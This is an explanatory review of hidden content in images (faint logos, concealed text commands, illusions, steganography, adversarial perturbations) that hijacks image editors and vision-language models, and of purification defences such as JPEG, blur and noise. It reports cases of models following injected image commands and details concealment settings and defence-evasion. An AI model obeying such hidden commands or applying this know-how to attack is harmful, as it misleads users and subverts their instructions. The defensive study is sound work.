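# Defences against hidden visual content in AI-generated images: purification, regeneration and their cost to the edit

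## Hidden content in images and the defences placed in front of a model

An image can contain content that a person is unlikely to notice but that a machine-learning model still responds to. Defences against this hidden content process the image before the model receives it, trying to remove what is hidden and keep what the user can see. Researchers call this purification.

In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) built an attack that worked on commercial editing models from Google and OpenAI. In the attack, a user asks a cheap online service for a portrait and gets one with a fashion brand's logo hidden in the plain background. The logo differs from the surrounding pixels by two brightness levels out of 255, which is too faint to see. When the user asks a second, reputable service to put a handbag in the person's hand, the new picture shows that brand's handbag,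 logo included, although nobody mentioned a brand.

### The chain of models

A generator makes the image, which goes to the user and may then spread through websites and chats. A defence processes the image and passes the result to a downstream model. (The handbag case had no defence.) The downstream model may be an editor, which changes an image according to a text instruction, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and responds with text or actions, such as clicking a link.

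Sun and colleagues consider two ways for an attacker to control the generator. In the first, the attacker runs the generation service and can reword the user's prompt and alter the pixels of the finished image. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes a text-to-image model to produce images containing faint logos, then uploads the model to a public repository. A user who downloads that model gets the logos even when running it on their own computer.

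Even if the generator hides nothing in an image, someone else can alter the image and repost it or put it on a web page before it reaches the downstream model. They may have good reasons, as when artists and photographers add protective perturbations, which are faint changes meant to stop others from editing or imitating their work. The defence is run by the downstream model's operator or by the user's own software, usually with access only to the image and no record of how it came about. In all of these cases, the downstream model is assumed to be uncompromised, because an attacker who controlled it could add the logo directly.

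### Forms of hidden content

The simplest form of hidden content is a low-contrast shape, which acts as a hint to the editor about what to draw. Sun and colleagues added a fixed offset to the red, green and blue values of every pixel inside a logo's outline. They took the threshold of visibility from a formula for the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an average viewer can perceive. At an offset of 1 or 2, all six test patterns were below the threshold. At 3 some were above it, and from 4 upwards all of them were. No human viewers took part, so the invisibility is only predicted, though the prediction is easy to believe for an offset of 2.

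Attackers can also hide near-invisible text in place of a logo, which lets them include a whole command. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation model to find large, even surfaces, such as pavement or water, in photographs of everyday scenes, and wrote instructions there in roughly the surface's own colour. In one of their recipes, a letter over a patch with the average colour (37, 36, 39) becomes (57, 56, 59), and a person glancing at the photograph sees pavement. GPT-4-turbo, which would normally describe the scene, sometimes output the attacker's chosen word instead. That recipe succeeded in at most 19% of attempts when the text sat in a single region. Using a single average colour for the whole text worked best, and the most effective concealed configuration reached 64%. Two of the commands had reached 100% in bright purple, so concealment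 substantially reduced the attack's success rate. The text was also less well hidden than the logos, since an offset of 20 is ten times the one Sun and colleagues used, and a viewer who zoomed in could probably find the writing.

Products have the same weakness. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes faint light blue text on a yellow background that Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, processed as a command when the user took a screenshot of the page. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, ran 594 attacks (by a later author's count) on four models and found them all susceptible. Text in an image can also steer models that turn one image into another, as Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation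 Models* when they printed phrases such as "make the character" plus an attribute onto portraits. Larger and more opaque lettering generally had more effect.

In a large-scale illusion, the hidden shape is about as big as the picture. A generator composes a street or a mountain lake so that its light and dark areas form a word or a face. People find the shape by stepping back or squinting, but models do worse. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 VLMs with direct questions. They recognised at most 5.36% of such shapes at full size, but nearly all the shapes once the image was shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. An illusion can therefore stay hidden from a model until a processing step reveals it.

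Optimised pixel perturbations are small changes to an image, computed to shift a model's output, and contain no logo or letter. Their maker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, adjusts all the pixels to increase the desired effect, and repeats. A size limit, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, keeps every colour value within $\epsilon$ of the original, so a person sees the same picture, perhaps with a little grain, while the model's internal representation of it changes a lot. The maker has to optimise against a particular model, called the surrogate, and the effect is often weaker on a different one. Much of the evidence on purifying images for editors concerns protective perturbations of this kind, where the usual roles are reversed. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the image's owner hides the signal and the "attacker"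 is the person who purifies the image.

Steganographic data is a message encoded in the image file's pixel values. The oldest method overwrites the last binary digit of each value, which changes it by at most one level; others alter the coefficients of a frequency transform, or train one neural network to hide the message and another to recover it. People can't see the message, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose model can read it. *Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) reports that commands hidden by a mixture of these methods changed VLMs' behaviour in 24.3% of attempts. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its result is surprising because a message in the last digits ordinarily needs a decoder built to look in the right place, and nobody trains a VLM's image encoder to do that. Invisible watermarks, which mark an image as AI-generated, use related techniques but are meant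 for a designated detector and are not intended to affect an editor. A thorough purifier may well remove them too.

### Frequencies, noise, codes and masks

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across an image. It is low in a sky that darkens slowly towards the horizon and high in the weave of a jacket. JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less exactly. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, keeps the coarse patterns and suppresses the fine ones. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) uses a low-pass filter to detect extremist symbols inside illusions, because heavy smoothing removes the local texture and leaves the large shape.

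An illusion is a strong, coarse pattern. A large, faint logo is also coarse, except at its edges, but very weak. Small text needs finer patterns to stay legible. Optimised perturbations are often among the finest patterns, which helps explain why JPEG compression weakens some of them. A filter that removes one form of hidden content can leave another intact or make it easier to see.

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo noise. The forward process mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in growing proportion:

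$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The model learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$ and removes it a little at a time. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. Purification adds only some noise to an existing image and then runs the same removal, which is meant to remove weak signals along with the noise.

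With the 1,000-step noise schedule that Cheng and colleagues give, 100 steps of noising add random variation of about 41 brightness levels to each pixel. This hides the logo's offset of 2 levels in any single pixel. But when the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 square are averaged, the noise falls to about 0.4 of a level and the offset is still there. The noise alone therefore does not destroy a large, flat shape, and whether the shape survives depends largely on what the model does while denoising.

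Many image models work on a compressed version of the image, produced by an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, adds and removes noise in this code. Compression can remove faint hidden detail, but a perturbation can also be optimised against the encoder so that two images that look identical get very different codes.

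In inpainting, a generative model fills in a marked region of an image, called the mask, so that it fits the rest. Everything outside the mask can stay unchanged. Defences that repaint only suspicious regions use this method.

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score. Researchers use this score to check whether an edited image still matches the user's prompt or has drifted towards the attacker's target. When Sun and colleagues added the logo to their images, the score fell only slightly, so a high score does not show that an image is clean.

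### The defender's problem

Write $x$ for the clean image, $h$ for the hidden content, $T$ for the defence, $E$ for the editor and $p$ for the user's instruction. The defender wants two things:

$$E(T(x+h),\,p) \approx E(x,\,p) \qquad \text{(security)}$$

$$E(T(x),\,p) \approx E(x,\,p) \qquad \text{(fidelity)}$$

A defence meets the security condition if an attacked image, after passing through it, leads to the same edit that the clean image would have produced. It meets the fidelity condition if it does not spoil the edit when the image was not attacked, which is by far the more common case. Doing nothing satisfies fidelity perfectly but gives no security. For a VLM, the conditions apply to the model's answer instead of the edited image.

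Zhao and colleagues come closest to this formulation in print. They compare the edit of a purified image with the edit of the clean original over 2,100 editing tasks, though in their setting a good match means that the owner's protection has failed. The clean-edit reference, $E(x,p)$, is available only in tests, since a working defence never has the clean image. Even a tester lacks it when a poisoned generator produces the logo and the portrait together, because no clean version of that portrait ever existed. The plus sign is a simplification for illusions, where the generator builds the scene around the hidden shape, so the shape cannot be subtracted. Many editors give a different picture each time they run, so "close" has to mean about as close as two edits of the same clean image are to each other.

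Some evidence suggests that the two conditions conflict. *DP^2-VL* (2026), which proposes a protective perturbation for private photos, found that diffusion purification with 100 steps noticeably weakened the protection and that stronger purification added little. The paper suggests this may be because stronger purification also distorted the content a model could have used to recognise people and their relationships.

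Most experiments report the attack success rate, which is simpler than the security condition. It is the share of attacked inputs on which the downstream model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on how success is judged. Cheng and colleagues counted a VLM's answer only if it matched the target exactly, while Sun and colleagues had another VLM look for the logo in the edited picture. The rate also needs a baseline, because editors sometimes draw famous logos unprompted. In Sun and colleagues' test, this happened in 2.7% of edits without any attack. A low attack success rate does not establish that the security condition holds, because a defence that replaced every picture with a grey rectangle would reduce the rate to almost nothing but ruin every edit.

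The matching measure for fidelity is clean cost, the performance a model loses on unattacked images because of the defence. For a VLM this can be a drop in correct answers, while for an image-editing model it is damage to the edit, which is harder to measure.

### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. A black-box attacker knows neither the downstream model's internals nor the defence, and can at most send inputs and look at outputs. Nagaraja and colleagues worked under this restriction. The hidden-logo attack requires even less knowledge, since the attacker need not know which editor the user will choose.

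A grey-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but is unaware of the defence. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested image classifiers in this setting by applying its defences to adversarial images and passing the results to a network trained on clean images. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the hidden content to pass through it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and the defence algorithm and lacks only a secret key.

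A defence that withstands a grey-box attacker can fail completely against an adaptive one. The strongest of the 2017 transformations had kept a classifier's accuracy above 60% under attack, and their designers had tried and failed to break them with full knowledge of how they worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports bypassing all of them.

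## The hidden-logo attack on image editors and the conditions it needs

The hidden-logo attack by Sun and colleagues uses a plain shape at a constant strength, and they did not tune it to get past any defence between the generator and the editor. It is a sensible first test because a purifier that fails against it is unlikely to stop an adaptive attacker.

### What the attacker controls

The victim, not the attacker, picks the editor and writes the edit instruction. But an attacker who runs a generation service can change the generation prompt to push the composition towards a plain background, then alter the finished pixels to place the logo there at exactly the strength they want.

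An attacker who uploads a poisoned model loses that control once somebody downloads it. The victim's prompts then determine what the model draws, and the model has to produce both the plain background and the faint logo unaided. This is hard to teach, because image generators learn to fill a picture with detail and to ignore tiny deviations. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with simple fine-tuning either left the logo out or drew it visibly. Their final method did better, but its models still sometimes produced no logo, or a visible one.

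*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes an earlier poisoning method that uses altered training images to make a model add a chosen, visible logo to its pictures without a trigger word. When Sun and colleagues tried the method with their own six logos, the model produced only Apple's and McDonald's, which appeared rarely and were always visible. The researchers suspect the model would occasionally have produced such common logos even without the poisoning.

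### How often the logo appeared

The generator in the tests was FLUX.1-dev, an openly available text-to-image model. Four of the six logos belong to real brands (Apple, Chanel, McDonald's and Mercedes-Benz). The other two, a flower and a Mount Fuji, are invented patterns that Sun and colleagues included to test whether an editor would reproduce a shape it had never encountered on a product. For each logo, they drew 100 pairs of prompts from *HQ-Edit* (2024), a dataset of about 200,000 edits. One prompt in each pair generates the picture and the other describes an edit to it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 made the edits, and Qwen3-VL 30B, an open VLM, judged whether the logo was visible on the intended object.

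Machines wrote most of these prompts, although Sun and colleagues describe them as real users' prompts. *HQ-Edit* collected some examples online and then used GPT-4V and DALL-E 3 to expand them into the full dataset. A language model also picked out the pairs that suited each logo. The results therefore measure how often the logo appears when the user happens to ask for a fitting object, not how often it appears across all uses of an editor.

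Against the baseline of 2.7% without an attack, Sun and colleagues measured these rates:

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest service: logo rendered | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| Poisoned model, once a logo is present: logo rendered | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Poisoned model, once a logo is present: logo rendered and imperceptible beforehand | 31.2% | 33.2% |

Each figure for the dishonest service rests on 600 edits, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap to 2.7%. Sun and colleagues report no check of Qwen3-VL, the judge, against human raters, but false detections cannot explain much of the gap either, because they would have raised the 2.7% too. The counts for invented patterns are less reliable, because a flat-topped volcano with snow on it could pass as the Fuji pattern, which is a looser standard than a three-pointed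 star on a car's bonnet.

The paper's abstract gives the average in the table's last row, 32.2%, as the share of edited images that the poisoned model pollutes, but the measurement excludes pictures in which the model failed to plant a logo. Sun and colleagues call the planting rate substantial for all six logos and lowest for Chanel's, whose crossing lines seem hard to learn. If, for example, a model planted its logo in 80% of its pictures, about 26% of the victim's edits would show a logo that had been imperceptible before editing.

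Real brands did better than the invented patterns, probably because the editors' training data contain many pictures of those logos on products. The Mercedes-Benz star was an exception when it came from a poisoned model. Gemini rendered it in only 15% of cases, perhaps because that model drew its outline blurred. If all six logos count equally, Gemini's average over the other five is about 50%, so the star is part of the reason Gemini's lead over GPT nearly vanishes in the second row.

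### What the attack depends on

A plain background matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues took 100 prompt pairs in which the edit adds a car, and generated one set of pictures with a smooth background filling most of the frame and another with no such constraint. They hid the Mercedes-Benz star in both at an offset of 2. Gemini rendered it far more often from the smooth pictures. To find out where the effect stops, they measured each picture's Shannon entropy,

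$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels that have colour $i$. A picture in a single colour has an entropy of 0, and one that uses eight colours equally often has an entropy of 3. Above 3, the success rate fell sharply and the editor rarely drew the logo. Sun and colleagues think the faint shape then has to compete with too much real content.

Entropy is a crude measure of smoothness because it ignores where the colours are. A checkerboard in two greys has an entropy of 1, while a sky that fades evenly through 64 shades has an entropy of 6, yet the sky would hide a large logo better. The threshold of 3 is a rule of thumb for pictures like those in this study. A defence could find risky regions better by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. Sun and colleagues' mitigation uses a segmentation model to find plain backgrounds and then repaints them.

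The requested edit matters just as much. With the Mercedes-Benz star hidden in 100 smooth pictures, Gemini rendered it in 45% of edits that added a car and in 4% of edits that added a bag. Across six kinds of object, from mountains to laptops, the rate rose with the CLIP similarity between the logo and the instruction. A hidden logo can therefore go through several edits without appearing, so a single edit that looks normal reveals little about whether the picture contains one. If one edit in ten added a car and all the others behaved like the bag, the star would appear in about 8% of edits. That is well below the headline figures, but it would still be a lot of free advertising on a service with many users.

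Smaller logos succeeded less often. Sun and colleagues tried contrast offsets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and success increased with the offset for nearly every logo. The invented patterns had much lower success at the smallest offset and needed a larger one to work. But the attacker can't raise the offset far, because logos start to become visible above 2. A plain background helps the editor find the logo, but it is also where a viewer would most easily notice it.

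Size, contrast and smoothness fit together if one thinks of the editor as a detector that adds up evidence over many pixels. For an ideal detector that knows the shape, and a background whose pixels vary independently, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma},$$

where $\delta$ is the offset, $N$ the number of pixels in the logo and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the background. Halving a logo's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels and so halves the ratio. Doubling the background's variation has the same effect.

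The formula also suggests that a busy background is weak protection. The study's pictures measure 768 by 768 pixels, so a logo covering a tenth of a picture has about 59,000 pixels. With $\delta = 2$ and a background that varies by 40 levels, the ratio is still about 12, high enough for an ideal detector to find the logo easily. Neighbouring pixels in real textures resemble each other, so the true ratio would be much lower. Even so, the logo may well be recoverable from some pictures in which Gemini did not respond to it, and a future editor might respond.

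Work on image encoders offers a loose parallel for the role of plain backgrounds. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from blank canvases and changed fewer than 1% of the colour values, keeping each change that moved the encoder's output towards a chosen target. With a CLIP-type encoder, 94.1% of the images matched their intended target better than any of 999 others, and the effect was strongest on plain starting images. However, the images show scattered coloured dots, and the researchers tested encoders, not editors.

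Sun and colleagues point out that editors of the Gemini and GPT type redraw the whole picture even for a small change. Such an editor reads the entire input again, including the faint logo, and may treat the logo as something the user wants even though nobody mentioned it. This explanation is plausible, but both editors are closed, and the study includes no open editor in which researchers could trace the signal from the input to the handbag.

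### Why pixel-error scores barely register the logo

Researchers often judge a purifier by how close its output is to the clean image, pixel by pixel. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts the mean squared error (MSE) into decibels, with higher values for closer matches. Take a logo that covers 10% of the pixels at an offset of 2 in every colour channel. The squared error is 4 inside the logo and 0 elsewhere:

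$$\text{MSE} = 0.1 \times 2^2 + 0.9 \times 0^2 = 0.4$$

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{0.4} \approx 52 \text{ dB}$$

The logo's PSNR of 52 dB is a very good score. An old steganography technique, overwriting the last binary digit of every colour value with random data, gives an MSE of 0.5 and a PSNR of about 51 dB, so by this measure the logo changes the image slightly less. PSNR depends only on the size of the errors, not their arrangement. Random specks with the same MSE would also score 52 dB but would contain nothing an image editor could use.

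A high PSNR can show that a purifier has kept the picture intact, but whether it has removed the logo only becomes clear after an edit. Suppose a purifier removes the logo but alters the picture a little everywhere, with an MSE of 20 against the clean image, or 35.1 dB. If the logo survived in full and the other errors were unrelated to it, the MSE would be 20.4 and the PSNR 35.0 dB, only 0.1 dB lower. Doing nothing at all would score 52 dB, well above the 34 dB for a purifier that removed the logo perfectly but shifted the whole picture by 5 levels.

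### Words that steer an image model

Before anyone attacked image editors with hidden logos, researchers had shown that words printed in an input image can influence an image-to-image model's output. In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed words on photographs of faces and prompted four models only to give the photographs an old film look. They measured the CLIP similarity between each new picture and the printed word. With "hat" printed four times in large letters, the average score rose from 17.4 to 22.6, and hats appeared in the pictures. The smallest lettering had no effect, and lettering at a quarter of full opacity produced less than a quarter of the gain. These results are changes in a similarity score, so they cannot be compared with the logo attack's success rates.

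A printed word can affect an edit even when the prompt is unrelated to it, such as a request for a film look when the word is about hats. The hidden star usually appeared only when the prompt asked for a car. This is probably because all four models pass the input image through CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions and tends to represent a written word much as it represents the thing itself. Stable Diffusion 3, which takes in the image through an autoencoder instead, was less sensitive to printed words.

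Cheng and colleagues also wrote the words in near-black, 15 levels above the black borders that held them. The average gain for "hat" fell from 5.3 to 1.0. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from the version built on FLUX, which gained 3.6, while the other three models barely changed. This is evidence that nearly invisible words can steer an image model, but the effect varied widely between models, and the offset was more than seven times that of the hidden logos.

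In their 2025 follow-up, Cheng and colleagues replaced single words with short commands. The same kinds of model were more susceptible to faint lettering than in the earlier study. For one target, text at a quarter of full opacity had about 40% to 90% of the effect of solid text, depending on the model. Among commercial systems, Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted the attack, but GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina produced visibly altered pictures, and commands influenced them more than single words did.

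Defences that work on the user's text did little in either set of experiments. Five filters that screen prompts for harmful content correctly let the harmless film-photo prompt through. Telling the model to ignore text in the image hardly changed the pictures. These results are a good reason to process the image itself.

### Newer editors

Both editors in the logo study now have successors. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares editing models, including GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2 alongside GPT-Image-1.5 and the original Nano Banana, the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash's image model. Nano Banana 2 beats the original on nearly every measure. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the hidden-logo attack on any of these newer editors. In the nearest recent work, *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied text-to-image generation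 and found that words a user wants drawn as lettering can also change the rest of the scene.

A better image editor may be more or less vulnerable to a hidden logo. It might pick up a faint logo more often because it follows its input more closely, or less often because it is better at identifying what the user asked for. Among VLMs, the first possibility has some support. Cheng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL almost never followed a printed command, while the 72-billion-parameter version did so about 90% of the time. In two other model families, though, the largest version was less susceptible than a middle-sized one. Anyone testing a defence on a current editor will have to measure that editor's undefended success rate, because the earlier figures of 52.3% and 36.5% may be far too high or too low.

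## Compression, resizing, blur and noise

The simplest purifiers are fixed transformations with no learned model. They process every image the same way, whether or not it contains hidden content, and run in a fraction of a second. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction round values, resizing and blur average neighbouring pixels, and added noise masks small differences with random ones.

How much hidden content compression, resizing, blur and noise remove depends on the content's size, its strength and how fine its detail is. The faint logo is hard for all of them to remove. Sun and colleagues mention compression only once, saying that others use it to remove fragile signals, whereas their logo is weak but has a meaningful shape. They report no test of this, but arithmetic can give a partial answer.

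### How JPEG rounds a picture

A JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is a weighted average of the three colours, so adding 2 to each adds 2 to the brightness and leaves the colour channels unchanged. The logo is therefore entirely in the brightness channel, which JPEG preserves best.

The encoder then subtracts 128 from every brightness value and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform turns the 64 values in each block into 64 coefficients, each measuring how much of one fixed pattern the block contains. The first pattern is flat, and its coefficient equals 8 times the block's average. The others are increasingly fine stripes and checks.

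Up to this point the brightness channel has lost almost nothing. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient $F$ by a step size $Q$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by $Q$ again and gets

$$\hat F = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}(F/Q).$$

Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes 0. The quality setting scales the step sizes. With the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the flat pattern has a step of 16 at quality 50, while some of the finest patterns have steps above 100. Some encoders use other tables, so the same quality number can give different step sizes in different programs.

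### The faint logo in numbers

The following figures are calculated from that example table, not measured on an editor. Adding 2 to every pixel in a block raises the block's first coefficient by 16.

| Quality | Step for the flat pattern | Logo's shift, in steps | Logo after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 8 | 2 | 2 grey levels |
| 50 | 16 | 1 | 2 grey levels |
| 20 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 or 5 grey levels |
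| 10 | 80 | 0.2 | 0 or 10 grey levels |

At qualities 75 and 50, the shift is a whole number of steps, so the logo keeps its full contrast on any flat background. At quality 20, the result depends on the background shade. On a background of grey level 203, the first coefficient is 8 × (203 − 128) = 600, or 15 steps. The logo, at level 205, gives 616, or 15.4 steps, which also rounds to 15. Both decode to 203, so the logo disappears.

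If the background is three levels darker, at 200, its coefficient is 14.4 steps and rounds to 14, while the logo's is 14.8 and rounds to 15. They decode to 198 and 203, so compression has made the logo's offset from the background two and a half times as large, enough to make it visible by Sun and colleagues' formula. The larger offset would probably also make the attack more likely to succeed, since their success rates rose with the offset.

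The logo survives on two of every five shades, where its offset becomes 5 levels, so its average over all shades is still the original 2. Coarser steps preserve the logo on fewer shades but make it stronger on those. On a backdrop that darkens gradually, the logo would show in some bands and vanish in others.

JPEG compression degrades the logo's outline more than its interior. In a block where the logo's edge runs down the middle, the coarsest striped pattern has a coefficient of about 7. This rounds to one quantisation step at qualities 75 and 50 and to zero at quality 20, where the edge shifts to the block grid. A logo 240 pixels wide still spans 30 blocks, so a bold shape could remain recognisable, though thin strokes would survive less well.

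### Fewer shades per colour

Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values. Keeping 5 of the 8 bits leaves 32 shades per colour, spaced 8 levels apart. On a flat grey background, a logo with an offset of 2 levels crosses a rounding boundary for two of every eight background values. Its offset grows to 8 levels for those two, and the logo disappears for the other six. With 6 bits, the logo survives on half of the background values with an offset of 4, and with 7 bits it always survives with an offset of 2. In general, when the spacing $q$ is larger than the original offset $\delta$, the logo survives on a share $\delta/q$ of background values, and its offset there becomes $q$.

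Coloured backgrounds are worse for the defender because red, green and blue are rounded separately, and the logo remains as a slight tint if any of the three crosses a boundary. If the three values' positions relative to the boundaries are independent, the chance that at least one crosses at 5 bits is $1 - 0.75^3$, or about 58%. An attacker who controls the background can also pick a shade on which the logo survives.

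### Resizing and blur

Halving an image's width and height replaces each square of four pixels with their average. Enlarging it again restores the size but not the detail. Inside a flat logo, all four pixels are shifted by the same amount, so their average is too. Even if a defence shrank a 768-pixel picture to 96 pixels, a logo 240 pixels wide would still be 30 pixels wide and differ from its background by 2 levels.

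A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. With a $\sigma$ of 5, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, about the scale of the strokes in small print, keeps less than a thousandth of its strength. One that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 95%. Halving the second pattern would take a $\sigma$ of about 19 pixels, which would ruin the photograph first.

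Both methods work better against small text. When Nagaraja and colleagues wrote commands in bright purple, reducing the font scale from 0.30 to 0.20 cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4-turbo from 38% to 10%, and at 0.10 the attack never worked. Shrinking the image should have a similar effect, unless the model's own preprocessing enlarges it again. But models recognise large-scale illusions more easily in a small image, so shrinking can make those attacks more effective.

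Blurred text can sometimes be recovered, though. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* describes tests by the network company Cisco in which small fonts, heavy blur and rotation all made written commands less effective. The researchers then added small perturbations, optimised on four open models, to images that were too degraded to work. On heavily blurred images, the success rate against Claude rose from 0% to 28%, although the text was no clearer to a human reader. These images were blurred before the perturbation was added. A defender would blur them afterwards, which might well remove the perturbation, so the test is little evidence about blur as a defence. It does show that a model can read text that is illegible to people.

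### Why noise hides a large shape poorly

Averaging over $N$ pixels shrinks independent errors by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, as it does with the noise that diffusion purification adds. For a logo of 59,000 pixels, it would take noise of nearly 500 levels per pixel, about twice the whole brightness range, to raise the average error to the offset of 2 levels. Noise of 20 levels already makes a photograph look badly grainy.

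Moderate noise may disrupt an editor more than this suggests, because the editor has never seen the logo and does not average over its exact outline. But noise does not cancel the offset, and it can even undo the effect of another transformation. For example, JPEG at quality 20 erased the logo on the background of level 203. If the defence adds noise of 20 levels before compressing, some blocks cross a rounding boundary, and this happens more often inside the logo than outside it. Averaged over many blocks, the logo is again about 2 levels brighter than its background. Engineers use the same effect, called dithering, to preserve faint gradients when they reduce the number of shades.

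### Optimised perturbations

JPEG compression that leaves the logo untouched can completely remove a finer pattern of the same strength. Suppose a perturbation consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between +2 and −2, so that it changes each pixel as much as the logo does. Its largest coefficient in a flat block is about 14.5, which is less than half the step of 31 used for that coefficient at quality 75, so it rounds to zero. All the other coefficients also round to zero, whatever the background shade.

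Real perturbations are larger and less regular. A random pattern of ±8 gives each of the 64 coefficients a typical size of 8. At quality 50, the step exceeds 50 for 38 of these coefficients, which would have to reach 25 to survive and almost never do. The coarsest patterns have steps of 10 to 16, so much of their share of the perturbation remains. Compression will probably defeat an attack that depends on the fine patterns but may not defeat one that depends on the coarse ones.

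Several experiments fit this account. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, computed perturbations that slant a VLM's answers, for example towards a positive tone. They tested three defences on MiniGPT-4, an open model:

| | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| Attack, no defence | 44% | 33% | 70% |
| Attack, JPEG | 23% | 10% | 63% |
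| Attack, Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 64% |
| Attack, diffusion purification | 23% | 11% | 72% |

JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate to roughly the rate at which clean images produce the same tone by chance. The paper's text reports similar results for Gaussian noise, but its table contradicts this. With noise, positive answers rose from 44% to 66%, and negative answers did not change. The neutral results are hard to interpret because two thirds of answers were neutral without any attack. One guess is that noise failed because it leaves the perturbation in place and the model pools evidence over many pixels, whereas JPEG rounds much of the perturbation away. The test used only 15 images.

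*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes an attack that makes a VLM answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. On a version of MiniGPT-4, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 28.4% to 3.9% on everyday photographs and from 52.9% to 20.6% on images containing text. This happened even though the attack penalises fine patterns and optimises the perturbation to survive blur, noise, scaling and rotation. The optimisation did not include JPEG compression.

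The effect of compression depends heavily on the quality setting. *DRIFT* (2026) uses an optimised patch to disrupt models that control robots. At quality 75 and above, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on two of the four sets of tasks. At around 50 to 60 and below, its success fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the four. A patch confined to one part of the view is not hidden in the same sense as a faint change across a whole image, but the sharp drop shows that testing at a single setting can be misleading. *Control Your View* (2026) attacks neural networks that compress images. In a case study with JPEG at quality 90, it found that its high-resolution perturbations were so fine-grained that preprocessing easily smoothed them. In both papers, the attack regained some of its success when the attacker accounted for the compression while optimising it.

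Other perturbations survive JPEG without such help. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) proposes a protective perturbation that stops a VLM from working out where a photograph was taken. The perturbation lost almost none of its effect when JPEG quality fell from 95 to 75, and little at 50. *V-Attack* (2025) reports that its perturbation withstood JPEG at quality 75 and a mild blur on LLaVA-1.5, another open VLM.

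A likely reason comes from work on stopping others from training models on one's images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the perturbation across all frequencies instead of one band. Models trained on the perturbed images did little better than guessing, even when the images had been through both JPEG compression and a low-pass filter. JPEG is therefore a reasonable defence against high-frequency perturbations, but a defender cannot assume that an unknown perturbation is high-frequency.

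Compression can also help detect perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal representation of an image with its representation of a compressed copy. For MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.88 for clean images and 0.56 for perturbed ones, a large enough gap to be usable. For LLaVA, the averages were 0.42 and 0.39, too close to separate them reliably. The method would probably also miss a faint logo, because mild compression leaves the logo in both copies.

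### Text that agents read

Optimised perturbations currently pose little threat to the leading commercial VLMs, at least when the attacker wants an exact output. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried three such attacks on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the goal was a specific tool call, the best attack succeeded in 10% of cases on Gemini and never on the other two. A tool call is a structured command an AI agent uses to act, for instance to pay a bill or delete a code repository.

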